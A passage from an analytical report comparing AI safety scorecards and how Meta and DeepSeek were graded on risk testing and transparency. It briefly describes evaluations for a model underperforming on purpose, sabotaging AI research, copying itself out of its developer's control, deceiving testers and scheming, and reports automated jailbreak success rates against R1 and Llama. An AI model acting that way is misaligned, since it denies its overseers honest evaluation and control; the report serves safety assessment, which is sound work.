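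Each grade also depends on which model was the flagship when the institute stopped collecting evidence. In December 2025 the panel assessed DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4.6. The institute listed no flagship model for Meta in that edition, although the panel graded Meta in every domain. In 2026 DeepSeek released V4 after the institute had chosen its companies. The grades may therefore be months behind a developer's newest release, which users can download as soon as the developer posts it.

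These problems matter less for the leading companies. The overall scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed by at most 0.07 between December 2025 and July 2026. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 over the same period, after rising by 0.65 in the previous one. A change in who was grading and what they expected seems at least as likely to explain these swings as DeepSeek becoming much more careful in the second half of 2025 and then less careful again.

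### What the Index takes from SaferAI

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute included SaferAI's scored assessment of each company's framework in the Safety Frameworks domain. From December 2025 it kept SaferAI's four headings, but its own panel did all the scoring. In 2026 institute staff used SaferAI's evidence for its ratings when writing the grading sheets.

The later arrangement, in which the panel scores the frameworks itself, is better because it gives a second opinion on the same documents. SaferAI and the panel do not always agree. In July 2025, when the index used SaferAI's assessment, Meta and Google DeepMind both received a D+ for their frameworks. This is consistent with SaferAI's own write-up, which rates the two about level. When the panel did the scoring in December, Google DeepMind got 2.45 (C+) and Meta got 1.62 (D+).

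Google had strengthened its framework in the meantime, adding risks from manipulation and from models that pursue goals of their own, and the Future of Life Institute reported that a reviewer praised the change. That may explain part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from judgement about how much Meta's faults matter. Both groups liked Meta's practice of defining the outcomes it wants to prevent, but the panel's report also criticised Meta for covering few risks and for not saying who could halt development. Reviewers who gave those faults more weight would place Meta well below Google, whereas SaferAI's fixed weights put the two side by side.

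The panel also grades companies that have no framework. In December 2025 it gave DeepSeek and Alibaba 0.55 and Zhipu 0.88 for Safety Frameworks. In July 2026 DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Zhipu and Alibaba got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Companies therefore can't avoid a low grade by publishing nothing, but they still have little incentive to publish a weak framework. xAI has published a framework and got a D, only one step above Zhipu and Alibaba.

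The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for the Existential Safety domain, and a non-profit that supports whistleblowers has helped it assess companies' whistleblowing policies.

### Secret grades and free weights

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential but publishes the evidence, the average grades, and anonymous quotations from reviewers' comments. Confidentiality could protect reviewers from pressure by the companies they grade, some of which may fund or employ the reviewers' colleagues.

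The averages don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 1.0 could mean that three people all gave a D, or that one gave a B and two gave an F. Some comments suggest real disagreement. On governance in July 2026, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F, and nobody outside the institute can tell whether that was unanimous. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Instead, in 2026 it published only letter grades for the domains, after giving numerical scores in the previous two editions.

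Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Consider an imaginary developer that lets outsiders test its model and pays bug bounties, each worth a B (3.0), but does nothing on the other four Risk Assessment indicators:

- A reviewer who weights all six indicators equally would arrive at 1.0, a D.
- One who gives half the weight to external testing, and a tenth to each of the others, would arrive at 1.8, a C-.
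- One who gives half the weight to dangerous-capability evaluations, and a tenth to each of the others, would arrive at 0.6, an F.

All three would have read the same sheet and agreed on every fact.

The institute's defence is that experts should be free to stress what they consider most critical. It concedes that this may make the grades inconsistent, and it describes the same tension in its later reports. The defence is partly reasonable, because fixed weights are also a judgement, and SaferAI's ranking of Meta against Google DeepMind depends on them. But SaferAI publishes its weights, so readers who disagree can change them and recalculate. Readers of the Index cannot do this because no one records a score for each indicator.

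### Can the institute be neutral?

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the Future of Life Institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute describes as "issued by FLI". The statement proposes a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

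If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, full marks on these two would raise a company's overall score by up to 0.14. That is small compared with the gap between Meta and Anthropic but large compared with the gaps in the lower group. In December 2025, Zhipu finished 0.02 ahead of Meta. Zhipu had answered the survey and Meta had not, and the reviewers noted that Zhipu's leadership had endorsed the statement. These two indicators could have decided the order, but reviewers were free to choose their own weights and may have ignored them, so no one can tell.

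The institute says the survey fills gaps in what companies disclose, and it groups the statement with other voluntary commitments such as the Seoul commitments. The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend, since answering questions about safety is a form of transparency, although a company benefits twice if its answers also improve its grades elsewhere. The indicator on the statement is harder to justify. The Seoul commitments concern what a company does with its own models, whereas the statement calls for a ban on a technology. A company could oppose the ban and still test its models well, or sign the statement without testing its models at all.

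The Future of Life Institute also campaigns more broadly. Its website carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future", has a "Take action" page, and lists the Index beside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" among the institute's projects. Some of the Index's recommendations also concern policy, such as its December 2025 recommendation that OpenAI and Google DeepMind lobby less against state AI safety laws.

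The Future of Life Institute relies on the panel to answer doubts about its independence. The institute says it picks reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, and they alone assign the grades. That is an important safeguard, but the institute still chooses the companies, indicators and reviewers, and its staff write the sheets. Some reviewers also hold strong views. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in comments published with the 2026 edition, the institute quotes him calling companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". People who study catastrophic risk are the obvious choice to grade preparations for it, but experts who thought the risk remote might mark Existential Safety very differently, or object to its making up a sixth of the total.

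One way to test whether this matters is to leave out Existential Safety and Information Sharing, the two domains where views on AI policy probably count most, and average the remaining four. The December 2025 scores give these results:

| Company | All six domains | Without the two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.77 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.47 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.26 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.35 |
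| Zhipu | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 1.08 |

The top three stay in the same order, and far ahead of the rest, so their lead does not depend on the institute's policy views. The main change is that Meta moves from sixth place to fourth, and from a D to a D+, because its worst grades came from its lobbying, its leaders' dismissal of existential risk and its lack of plans for controlling future systems. Readers who think those things belong in a safety grade will prefer the official order, but for those who mainly want to know about testing, safeguards and governance, Meta was already ahead of the three Chinese developers in December 2025, seven months before the Index put it there.

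## AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

SaferAI rated Meta's safety framework about level with Google DeepMind's, while the AI Safety Index graded Meta far lower overall. Two other scorecards help explain the disagreement because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, credited companies for actions that reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), credits them for publishing information on subjects from training data to water use.

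### AI Lab Watch's categories and weights

Stein-Perlman launched the scorecard in May 2025 to replace an older one of his own. He listed actions that he thinks AI companies should take and collected public information on what they were doing. He then grouped the criteria into seven categories, weighting each by how much it currently matters for safety and how much the criteria reveal. AI Lab Watch (2025) showed these scores on 13 July 2025, along with 3% each for xAI and Microsoft:

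| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
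| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 1% |

Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials, and preparations for checking how a model would behave in high-stakes situations. Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. Misuse prevention applies to models that a company serves through an API. Extreme security means protecting weights from the world's most capable hacking organisations.

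### What AI Lab Watch found at Meta and DeepSeek

Stein-Perlman gave Meta 1% for risk assessment because he found almost nothing to credit in its public record of testing for dangerous capabilities, and he found nothing to credit in DeepSeek's. The standard was strict, and even Anthropic earned less than half the available marks, but a company could still score well above zero, as Google did with 29%.

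Google led Meta by about 16 points overall. Risk assessment, where the gap was 28 points and the weight was 27%, accounts for 7.6 of them, and safety research for another 3.9. Google led in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could have reversed the order. This makes the result more robust than SaferAI's ranking of the two companies, which changes with the weights.

Meta earned 3.9 points (0.14 × 28) for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers, and less than one point for everything else. Such research may be valuable, but it is poor evidence that Meta tested a particular model before releasing its weights.

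When Stein-Perlman announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. One commenter called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. A reply defended the numbers as much better than nothing. The objection is fair for small differences, such as Meta's 5% against xAI's 3%, but it matters less for large ones, such as Google's 29% against Meta's 1% in testing.

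A high testing score would not have meant the tests were reassuring, either. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's newsletter published a post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims".

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason. In a copy of the site that includes the notice, Meta's risk-assessment score appears to have risen to 6%, if the companies are still in the same order as in July, while DeepSeek's is still 0%. With the July weights, and assuming the two categories missing from the copy did not change, Google's final overall score would be about 20% and Meta's between 5% and 6%.

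### How the Transparency Index works

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products build on, and the team scored each company on one flagship model. Each indicator is worth one point, which a company either earns or does not. The indicators fall into three domains:

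- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what goes into the model, such as training data, human labour, computing power, energy and cost.
- **Model** (30) covers the model's design, capabilities and risks, the measures to reduce those risks, and how the company releases it.
- **Downstream** (36) covers who uses the model, how the company monitors it and enforces its usage policies, and whether it protects whistleblowers.

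A company earns the point for disclosing the required information in the required form, even if the information is unflattering. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta disclosed 7.38 million hours of chip time for training its Llama 4 models. Meta still received no point for computing power, because the indicator requires a count of calculations, and none for training time, because Meta did not give the number of days or weeks.

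In April 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index team contacted 23 companies. Seven, including Meta and IBM, agreed to write reports covering all 100 indicators. The team wrote reports for six more, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, from public documents. A Chinese-speaking member read the Chinese sources, and an AI agent searched for anything the human researchers had missed. The team did not score Zhipu, which did not reply to the invitation.

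Two members of the Index team scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its draft scores. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and the replies raised scores by almost ten points on average. A company can therefore improve its score by publishing information in response to the Index, and encouraging this is one of the Index's aims.

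The paper discloses several possible conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, helped write the EU's Code of Practice. Neither fact bears much on the open-weight developers' scores.

### The 2025 scores

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the paper gives the other companies' totals. The table also shows the share of points each company earned on the five risk indicators.

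| Developer | Model scored | Weights public | Who wrote the report | Total | Risk indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | IBM | 95 | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | Index team | 32 | 20% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Meta | 31 | 20% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Index team | 26 | 0% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | Index team | 18 | 0% |

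The paper gives Meta's total as 28 in one passage, but the correct total is 31. Stanford University (2025) also reported 31, and the published average of 40.69 matches only that total.

The Index covers one flagship model for each company, and by 2025 Mistral's was Medium 3, a closed model offered only through an API. Mistral's 18 points are therefore evidence about the company, but they do not describe its downloadable models.

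Meta's score fell sharply from 60, and Mistral's from 55. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and many had become stricter. These changes cannot fully explain the declines, because IBM rose from 64 to 95 on the same indicators. Wan and colleagues also found that Meta had stopped making specific disclosures. For example, it published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

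DeepSeek scored one point higher than Meta, although the AI Safety Index had placed it well below Meta in July 2025. DeepSeek disclosed more about computing power, including how long its final training run took and what hardware it used, while Meta disclosed more about protections for people who build products on its models. They tied on the risk indicators.

### Why open-weight developers differ so much

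Developers with open flagship models scored 50 on average, compared with 35 for the others. IBM accounts for much of that lead, and without it the open developers average 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are arguably the most prominent, average only 30.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can study its architecture, so its developer gains little by keeping that secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned 75% on basic information about the model, while Google, OpenAI and Mistral earned 0%. But the weights do not show what the developer tested, who ran the tests or what the results were, so the developer has to publish that separately.

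Wan and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to who the companies sell to. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products and may want evidence that it is safe. IBM advertises its Granite models on "enterprise-grade trust". Consumers are less likely to choose a chatbot based on whether its maker published details of its training data. Amazon also sells to businesses but scored 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness.

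Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they could reveal information that no outsider would have found. Companies that did not write reports were at the greatest disadvantage on upstream indicators, 59% of which were awarded only to companies that did, compared with 17% in the model domain, which includes risk. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's low risk scores are therefore less likely to result from how the team collected its evidence. Meta wrote its own report and still earned only one risk point.

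Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet about risk in particular. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while published risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. All developers face these incentives, but IBM's score shows that a company can disclose despite them.

The companies mostly cited trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that disclosing exact figures for computing power could help competitors and make its models easier to reverse-engineer. Meta wrote only "Not disclosed" for its sources of licensed data and human-written training data. DeepSeek did not write a report but engaged with the team after seeing its draft scores. Of the companies that declined to take part, one said its staff were too busy and another said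 this kind of transparency did not suit a company selling to businesses.

### The indicators on testing before release

The five risk indicators, and the companies that earned each point, are:

- **A list of the risks the developer considered.** Nine companies earned this point, including IBM, AI21 Labs, Meta and DeepSeek.
- **Risk tests before release, with results published at release.** IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI earned it.
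- **Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests.** Only IBM earned it.
- **The names of outside organisations that tested the model before release.** IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, earned it.
- **The names of outside parties under contract to evaluate risks.** IBM, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI earned it.

The paper does not name every company that earned the first and fourth points, but its totals determine which ones did. Only nine companies earned any risk points, so they must be the nine that listed their risks. Subtracting the points that Wan and colleagues explicitly assign leaves two, one for IBM and one for Writer.

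Meta and DeepSeek earned their single point for listing risks. On the four indicators that concern actual tests, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral all scored zero, while AI21 Labs earned two points and IBM all four. This agrees with AI Lab Watch's scores of 1% for Meta and 0% for DeepSeek. Both scorecards used public information, however, so a company may have run tests and kept them private.

IBM's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. Its risk results include scores for explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaks of personal information, mostly between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale where higher is better. These tests cover everyday harms, so a company can earn the point without running any dangerous-capability evaluation. The published results were also for Granite 3.0, while the Index scored the later Granite 3.3.

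The risk indicators also have little effect on the total score. If IBM had disclosed nothing about risk, it would still have scored 90, 18 points more than Writer in second place.

Even when considered separately, the Index's risk indicators cannot distinguish companies that publish some results from companies that publish none. Google earned one risk point, the same as Meta and DeepSeek, although AI Lab Watch gave it 29% for risk assessment. The Index gives a point for test results only if the company publishes them when it releases the model, so late or partial results can earn nothing. AI Lab Watch's finer scale allows a better comparison of Google with Meta, but its 2025 scorecard left out Alibaba and Mistral, so the Index has more useful evidence on those two companies.

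## Meta: a better grade after its flagship was no longer open-weight

Meta was the only company whose score in the AI Safety Index rose between December 2025 and July 2026. During those months it replaced its flagship Llama models, which anyone could download, with Muse Spark, which it kept on its own servers. It also published much more about testing Muse Spark than it had about testing Llama 4. The higher grade therefore rests largely on tests of a closed model, and Meta judged that model safe to release partly because it was closed.

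### Llama and the 2025 grades

Meta released Llama 4 in April, while the Future of Life Institute was collecting evidence for its July 2025 edition, which it did from 24 March to 24 June. The panel gave Meta a D for Risk Assessment. The institute found that only three of the seven companies, not including Meta, had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. The Transparency Index's later scores for Llama 4 were consistent with this.

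The institute's report advised Meta to:

- test more for risks, and publish the results in its model cards;
- publish its full whistleblowing policy;
- spend much more on technical safety research, especially on tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections meant to survive when a user fine-tunes a model.

It gave these as examples of changes companies could make with relatively modest effort. That seems optimistic for the third, since anyone trying to remove the safeguards has the whole model and unlimited time.

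Meta got another D in December 2025, and Muse Spark was the first new model the panel could assess after that.

### What Meta tested on Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Life After Llama* describes it as a closed model and the company's first AI model in a year. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) also called it proprietary, and reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would include new open-source models. The Future of Life Institute recorded the weights as protected.

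In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company set out its tests in three areas of catastrophic risk and the evidence behind its decision to launch. The institute's grading sheet summarises the results:

| Area of risk | Meta's rating | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | "High" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | The safeguards reduce the risk |
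| Cybersecurity | Moderate | The model would not materially change the threat |
| Loss of control | "Moderate or lower" | The model cannot yet do long, creative research on its own |

**Chemical and biological tests.** Meta tested whether the model knew science that could be used for harm as well as good, whether it could find faults in laboratory procedures, and whether it could act as an agent, using software tools to carry out scientific tasks with many steps. Meta also tested a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The results were strong enough that Meta could not rule out that the model, if released without safeguards, would "substantially contribute" to one of its threat scenarios. Meta ran the most sensitive tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, so it treated those results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

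The cybersecurity tests included hacking exercises, more realistic attacks, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Meta concluded that Muse Spark would not materially change the threat from attacks on whole networks, mass exploitation of critical software flaws, or large-scale fraud.

**Loss-of-control tests.** Meta examined whether it could trust its own tests, since a model might perform badly on purpose. It also examined whether its monitoring worked and whether the model tended to sabotage AI research or copy itself out of Meta's control. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, one of the tools was PropensityBench, a set of tests developed by researchers at the university and the data company Scale AI.

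Meta gave an unusual amount of detail about elicitation. On the Cybench hacking problems, it reported the model's success rate when allowed between one and thirty attempts, and let the model submit up to 100 answers per problem. It gave the model a computer with standard hacking tools and condensed the model's working notes during long tasks so that it did not run out of memory. In the biology tests, some agents had computational biology software. For DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral, the sheet's entry on elicitation is "Not Mentioned".

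Meta has kept publishing reports on its models. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents work on a problem together, which Meta concluded stayed within the same risk thresholds as the original. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version in more than 100 pages. SaferAI's worry that a system card may record something a company did only once applies less to Meta now than it did in 2025.

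### Outside testers and missing tests

Meta named eight outside organisations that worked on Muse Spark:

- Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests.
- Handshake AI tested whether people could talk it out of its refusals.
- Apollo Research looked for deception, and for signs that the model knew it was being tested.
- Irregular tested its hacking ability.
- Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biosecurity, including the design of experiments and the interpretation of results.

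The outside testers had access to a helpful-only version, or to a base model without safety training or filters. They finished before Meta put the model into broad internal use, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished only after OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.5. The institute seems to have overlooked this, because its discussion of the results describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use.

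The number of testers named is less reassuring than it looks. The sheet has no information on whether they were financially independent of Meta or free to publish what they found. The institute notes in its section on military contracts that Meta backs Scale AI. The four biosecurity organisations seem to have helped Meta build and interpret its tests as much as they checked them. The list includes no government body, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute tested both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

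The institute's account of Meta's bug bounty is inconsistent. Its list of Meta's progress includes "Bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", but according to the grading sheet, the programme covers only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, with rewards from $500 to $30,000, and Meta had not updated it since releasing Muse Spark. OpenAI, by contrast, offered $25,000 to the first person to break GPT-5.5's biological safeguards completely. If the sheet is right, at least one reviewer may have credited Meta for a bounty on catastrophic risks that it did not offer.

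The panel's main criticism specific to Meta's testing was that it did not evaluate manipulation, meaning whether the model could deceptively change people's beliefs or behaviour. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both reported such tests. No company, including Meta, reported a human uplift trial or an independent review of its evaluations for the models in this edition. Meta had run uplift trials in 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and reported no significant uplift.

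### How Meta rose from sixth place to fourth

Meta would have risen to fourth in July 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Zhipu, which had been ahead of it, fell to 0.65 and 0.88.

The improvement in its score, from 1.10 to 1.32, came from several domains:

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | D+ | D+ | D- |
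| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D- | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | D | D- | D+ |

Better testing can have added at most 0.09 to Meta's overall score, because its Risk Assessment score was 1.18 in December and a D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to just below 1.7. Information Sharing rose by two steps, more than any other domain, and added between 0.05 and 0.17. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, and Meta answered the institute's survey for the first time.

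The D+ for Risk Assessment seems harsh by the institute's grading scale. A D means fragmented assessments with weak elicitation and no external review, while a C means partial assessments with uneven elicitation and little external input. Meta's evidence fits the C better. The reviewers may have become stricter, since the leaders' grades in this domain fell. Meta's gap to the leaders narrowed.

Meta's decision not to release its flagship's weights had only a small direct effect on its grade. One of the nine indicators under Current Harms covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. The sheet lists Meta's frontier weights as protected, but lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Llama 4 Maverick, the last Llama release. Another indicator in the same domain credits companies for weights that users can run privately, and the sheet appears to list Meta's frontier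 weights as available. Reviewers may therefore have seen Meta credited both for withholding its weights and for releasing them.

Despite any gains there, Meta's Current Harms grade fell by two steps. A New Mexico jury had found the company liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state had also alleged that Zuckerberg approved letting minors use romantic chatbots, which Meta disputed. The institute had no scores for Muse Spark on any of its four sets of safety benchmarks, so reviewers graded Meta without the evidence that most clearly distinguished the other companies from one another.

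The effect of the change was mostly indirect. Meta released Muse Spark with a detailed account of its risks, and because the model was closed, Meta could count its safeguards towards a lower risk rating.

### Safeguards that a downloader could remove

Meta attributed Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to system-level guardrails, safety training after the main training run, and filtering of the training data. Someone who downloaded the model could skip the guardrails and often undo the safety training. Filtering would last longest, because a user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

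Filtering the training data does not seem to have been enough on its own. Meta could not have undone the filtering without retraining Muse Spark, so the version it tested without safeguards had presumably learned from the filtered data too, and it still reached "high". If Meta had released the weights, that rating would have been the relevant one, and it is above the "moderate or lower" that Meta's framework requires for deployment.

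Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its assistant, and described the model as within safe margins "given its deployment context". These limits are reasonable for a claim about a closed model, but a reader who sees only Meta's D+ could easily miss them, because none of the six Risk Assessment indicators covers whether the conclusion would hold for a model that users can modify.

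The "high" rating does not prove that an open release would have been disastrous. Meta said it could not rule out a substantial contribution to harm, which is a cautious standard, and it is hard to know how much a model that does well on tests would help someone in a real laboratory. But the tests could also understate the danger, because Meta ran the most sensitive ones without the tools that a determined user could add.

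The cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings would carry over better to an open-weight release. Meta based them mainly on what the model could not do, and removing its safeguards would not make it better at hacking. Someone with the weights could still train it further on hacking tasks or build better tools around it, so the ratings would need a margin for later improvement. Giving the model thirty attempts at a problem provides some margin, but months of work by outsiders would improve its results more.

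### How Meta's framework treats open release

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in July 2025. The Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta calls version 2, is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark's release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta set the thresholds for Muse Spark before or after it saw the model's test results.

Under the new framework, Meta plans for release by setting out each frontier model's expected capabilities and intended form of deployment, which can be internal, limited, controlled, closed release or open release. It also picks a "reference class" of comparable models to help anticipate risks. Applied strictly, this process should lead Meta to assess a model intended for open release without counting safeguards that users can remove. That would improve on the narrower stress-testing commitment that SaferAI criticised.

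A risk falls within the framework only if it meets four conditions:

- Meta can describe a plausible path to the harm and simulate it.
- The harm would be catastrophic, meaning devastating, large in scale and possibly irreversible.
- People could not cause the harm in that way without general-purpose AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

The third condition matters most for open-weight models. It compares the model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so a risk should stay in scope even when rival models already pose it. Under Meta's earlier "uniquely enable" standard, such a risk could fall out of scope.

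The panel raised Meta's Safety Frameworks grade from a D+ to a C-. Reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling" but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks, the one area where Meta had rated its own model "high". They also objected that the framework narrowed which risks counted, did not disclose its thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment decisions. Meta may since have addressed the last objection. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg published a letter giving Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models. The change will matter less if the board can only approve the criteria and cannot stop a release that management wants.

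### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

Meta went back to open weights two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch of Muse Glimmer on 10 August, along with a long essay by Zuckerberg arguing that US restrictions benefit foreign labs. No edition of the Index has yet graded Meta on Glimmer.

Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model from the Muse family. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scored it at 35 on an index of general ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, the last model Meta had let people download, and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, the closed flagship at the time.

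Meta did report some safety results for it. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* lists safety, chemical and biological benchmarks among those with published results. This is relevant evidence, and more than several other open-weight developers have provided, but benchmark scores cover much less than Meta's tests of Muse Spark, which used agent tasks, helpful-only versions and outside biosecurity experts. A more useful test would use a copy of the model that testers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals and perhaps trained further on biology.

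Meta could reasonably reply that Glimmer adds little to the risk. Artificial Analysis gave similar scores to the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 (36) and Qwen3.6 27B (38), so people who wanted a model of this ability already had one. But that argument makes each release easier to justify than the last, and it depends on the models having similar dangerous skills. General scores don't show that, especially for a model that learned from a family whose first flagship had reached "high" on chemical and biological risk.

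Meta has clearly made one of the three changes that the institute recommended in July 2025, which was to test more and publish the results. It partly followed the recommendation on whistleblowing by describing its policy in the 2026 survey, although only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Its survey response is also the clearest sign that it has engaged with its grades. The Index may have encouraged these changes, but so may laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model.

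Of the institute's advice, the part on tamper-resistant safeguards matters most to people who download Meta's models. By June 2026 the institute had found no such safeguards in Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta had avoided the problem for Muse Spark by keeping the weights private. The institute's July 2026 recommendations to Meta no longer mentioned such safeguards. A month later Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, its most permissive yet, which lets users modify the model freely.

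Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). This would be harder to justify than releasing Glimmer, because Muse Spark 1.2 is a successor to the model that Meta rated "high" without safeguards. To release it under its April reasoning, Meta would have to show that the new model stays at "moderate" after users remove its refusals and run it without Meta's filters.

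## DeepSeek: failing grades and little published testing

Meta's grade improved after it published a long account of its tests on a closed model. DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its leading models, received an F in two of the three editions of the AI Safety Index that covered it. In each edition, the panel had little or no published testing to grade. The evidence behind the F grades does not establish that DeepSeek doesn't test its models.

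### The zero for R1

The Future of Life Institute first graded DeepSeek in July 2025. Its panel assessed R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released in January with a 22-page technical report. Institute staff found nothing about safety evaluations in the report. They looked for tests in four areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and scheming) and found none for R1. They also found no human uplift trial, outside testing before release, or bug bounty.

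DeepSeek scored exactly 0 for Risk Assessment, so every reviewer who graded it in that domain must have given it an F. Other companies seem to have earned credit for modest disclosures. Zhipu devoted one page of a 12.5-page report to safety evaluations and scored 0.35. Meta listed the kinds of tests it had run on Llama 4, without giving results, and scored 1.00.

The zero depends partly on how staff score the indicator on dangerous capabilities. They take their evidence from model cards and give priority to the four areas above. Even if DeepSeek had published tests of R1 for racist answers or leaks of personal data, the results would probably have had little effect on this score.

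DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's survey, which staff sent out on 28 May with a deadline of 17 June. That is weak evidence about its testing, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had both published substantial tests, did not answer either.

DeepSeek's overall score of 0.37 came entirely from two domains, Current Harms and Governance & Accountability. Its governance score of 1.35 was higher than Google DeepMind's or Meta's, partly because reviewers marked those two companies down for lobbying against AI laws.

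### What outsiders found in R1

The July 2025 edition also used tests that outsiders had run on R1. The most striking came from Cisco's Robust Intelligence team and the University of Pennsylvania, which published their results on 31 January 2025, the month R1 came out. The researchers picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The prompts covered cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities, harassment, chemical and biological weapons, and general harm. The researchers then used automated attacks to try to jailbreak each model, meaning to get past its safeguards and make it answer. The institute reported these success rates:

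| Model | Developer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
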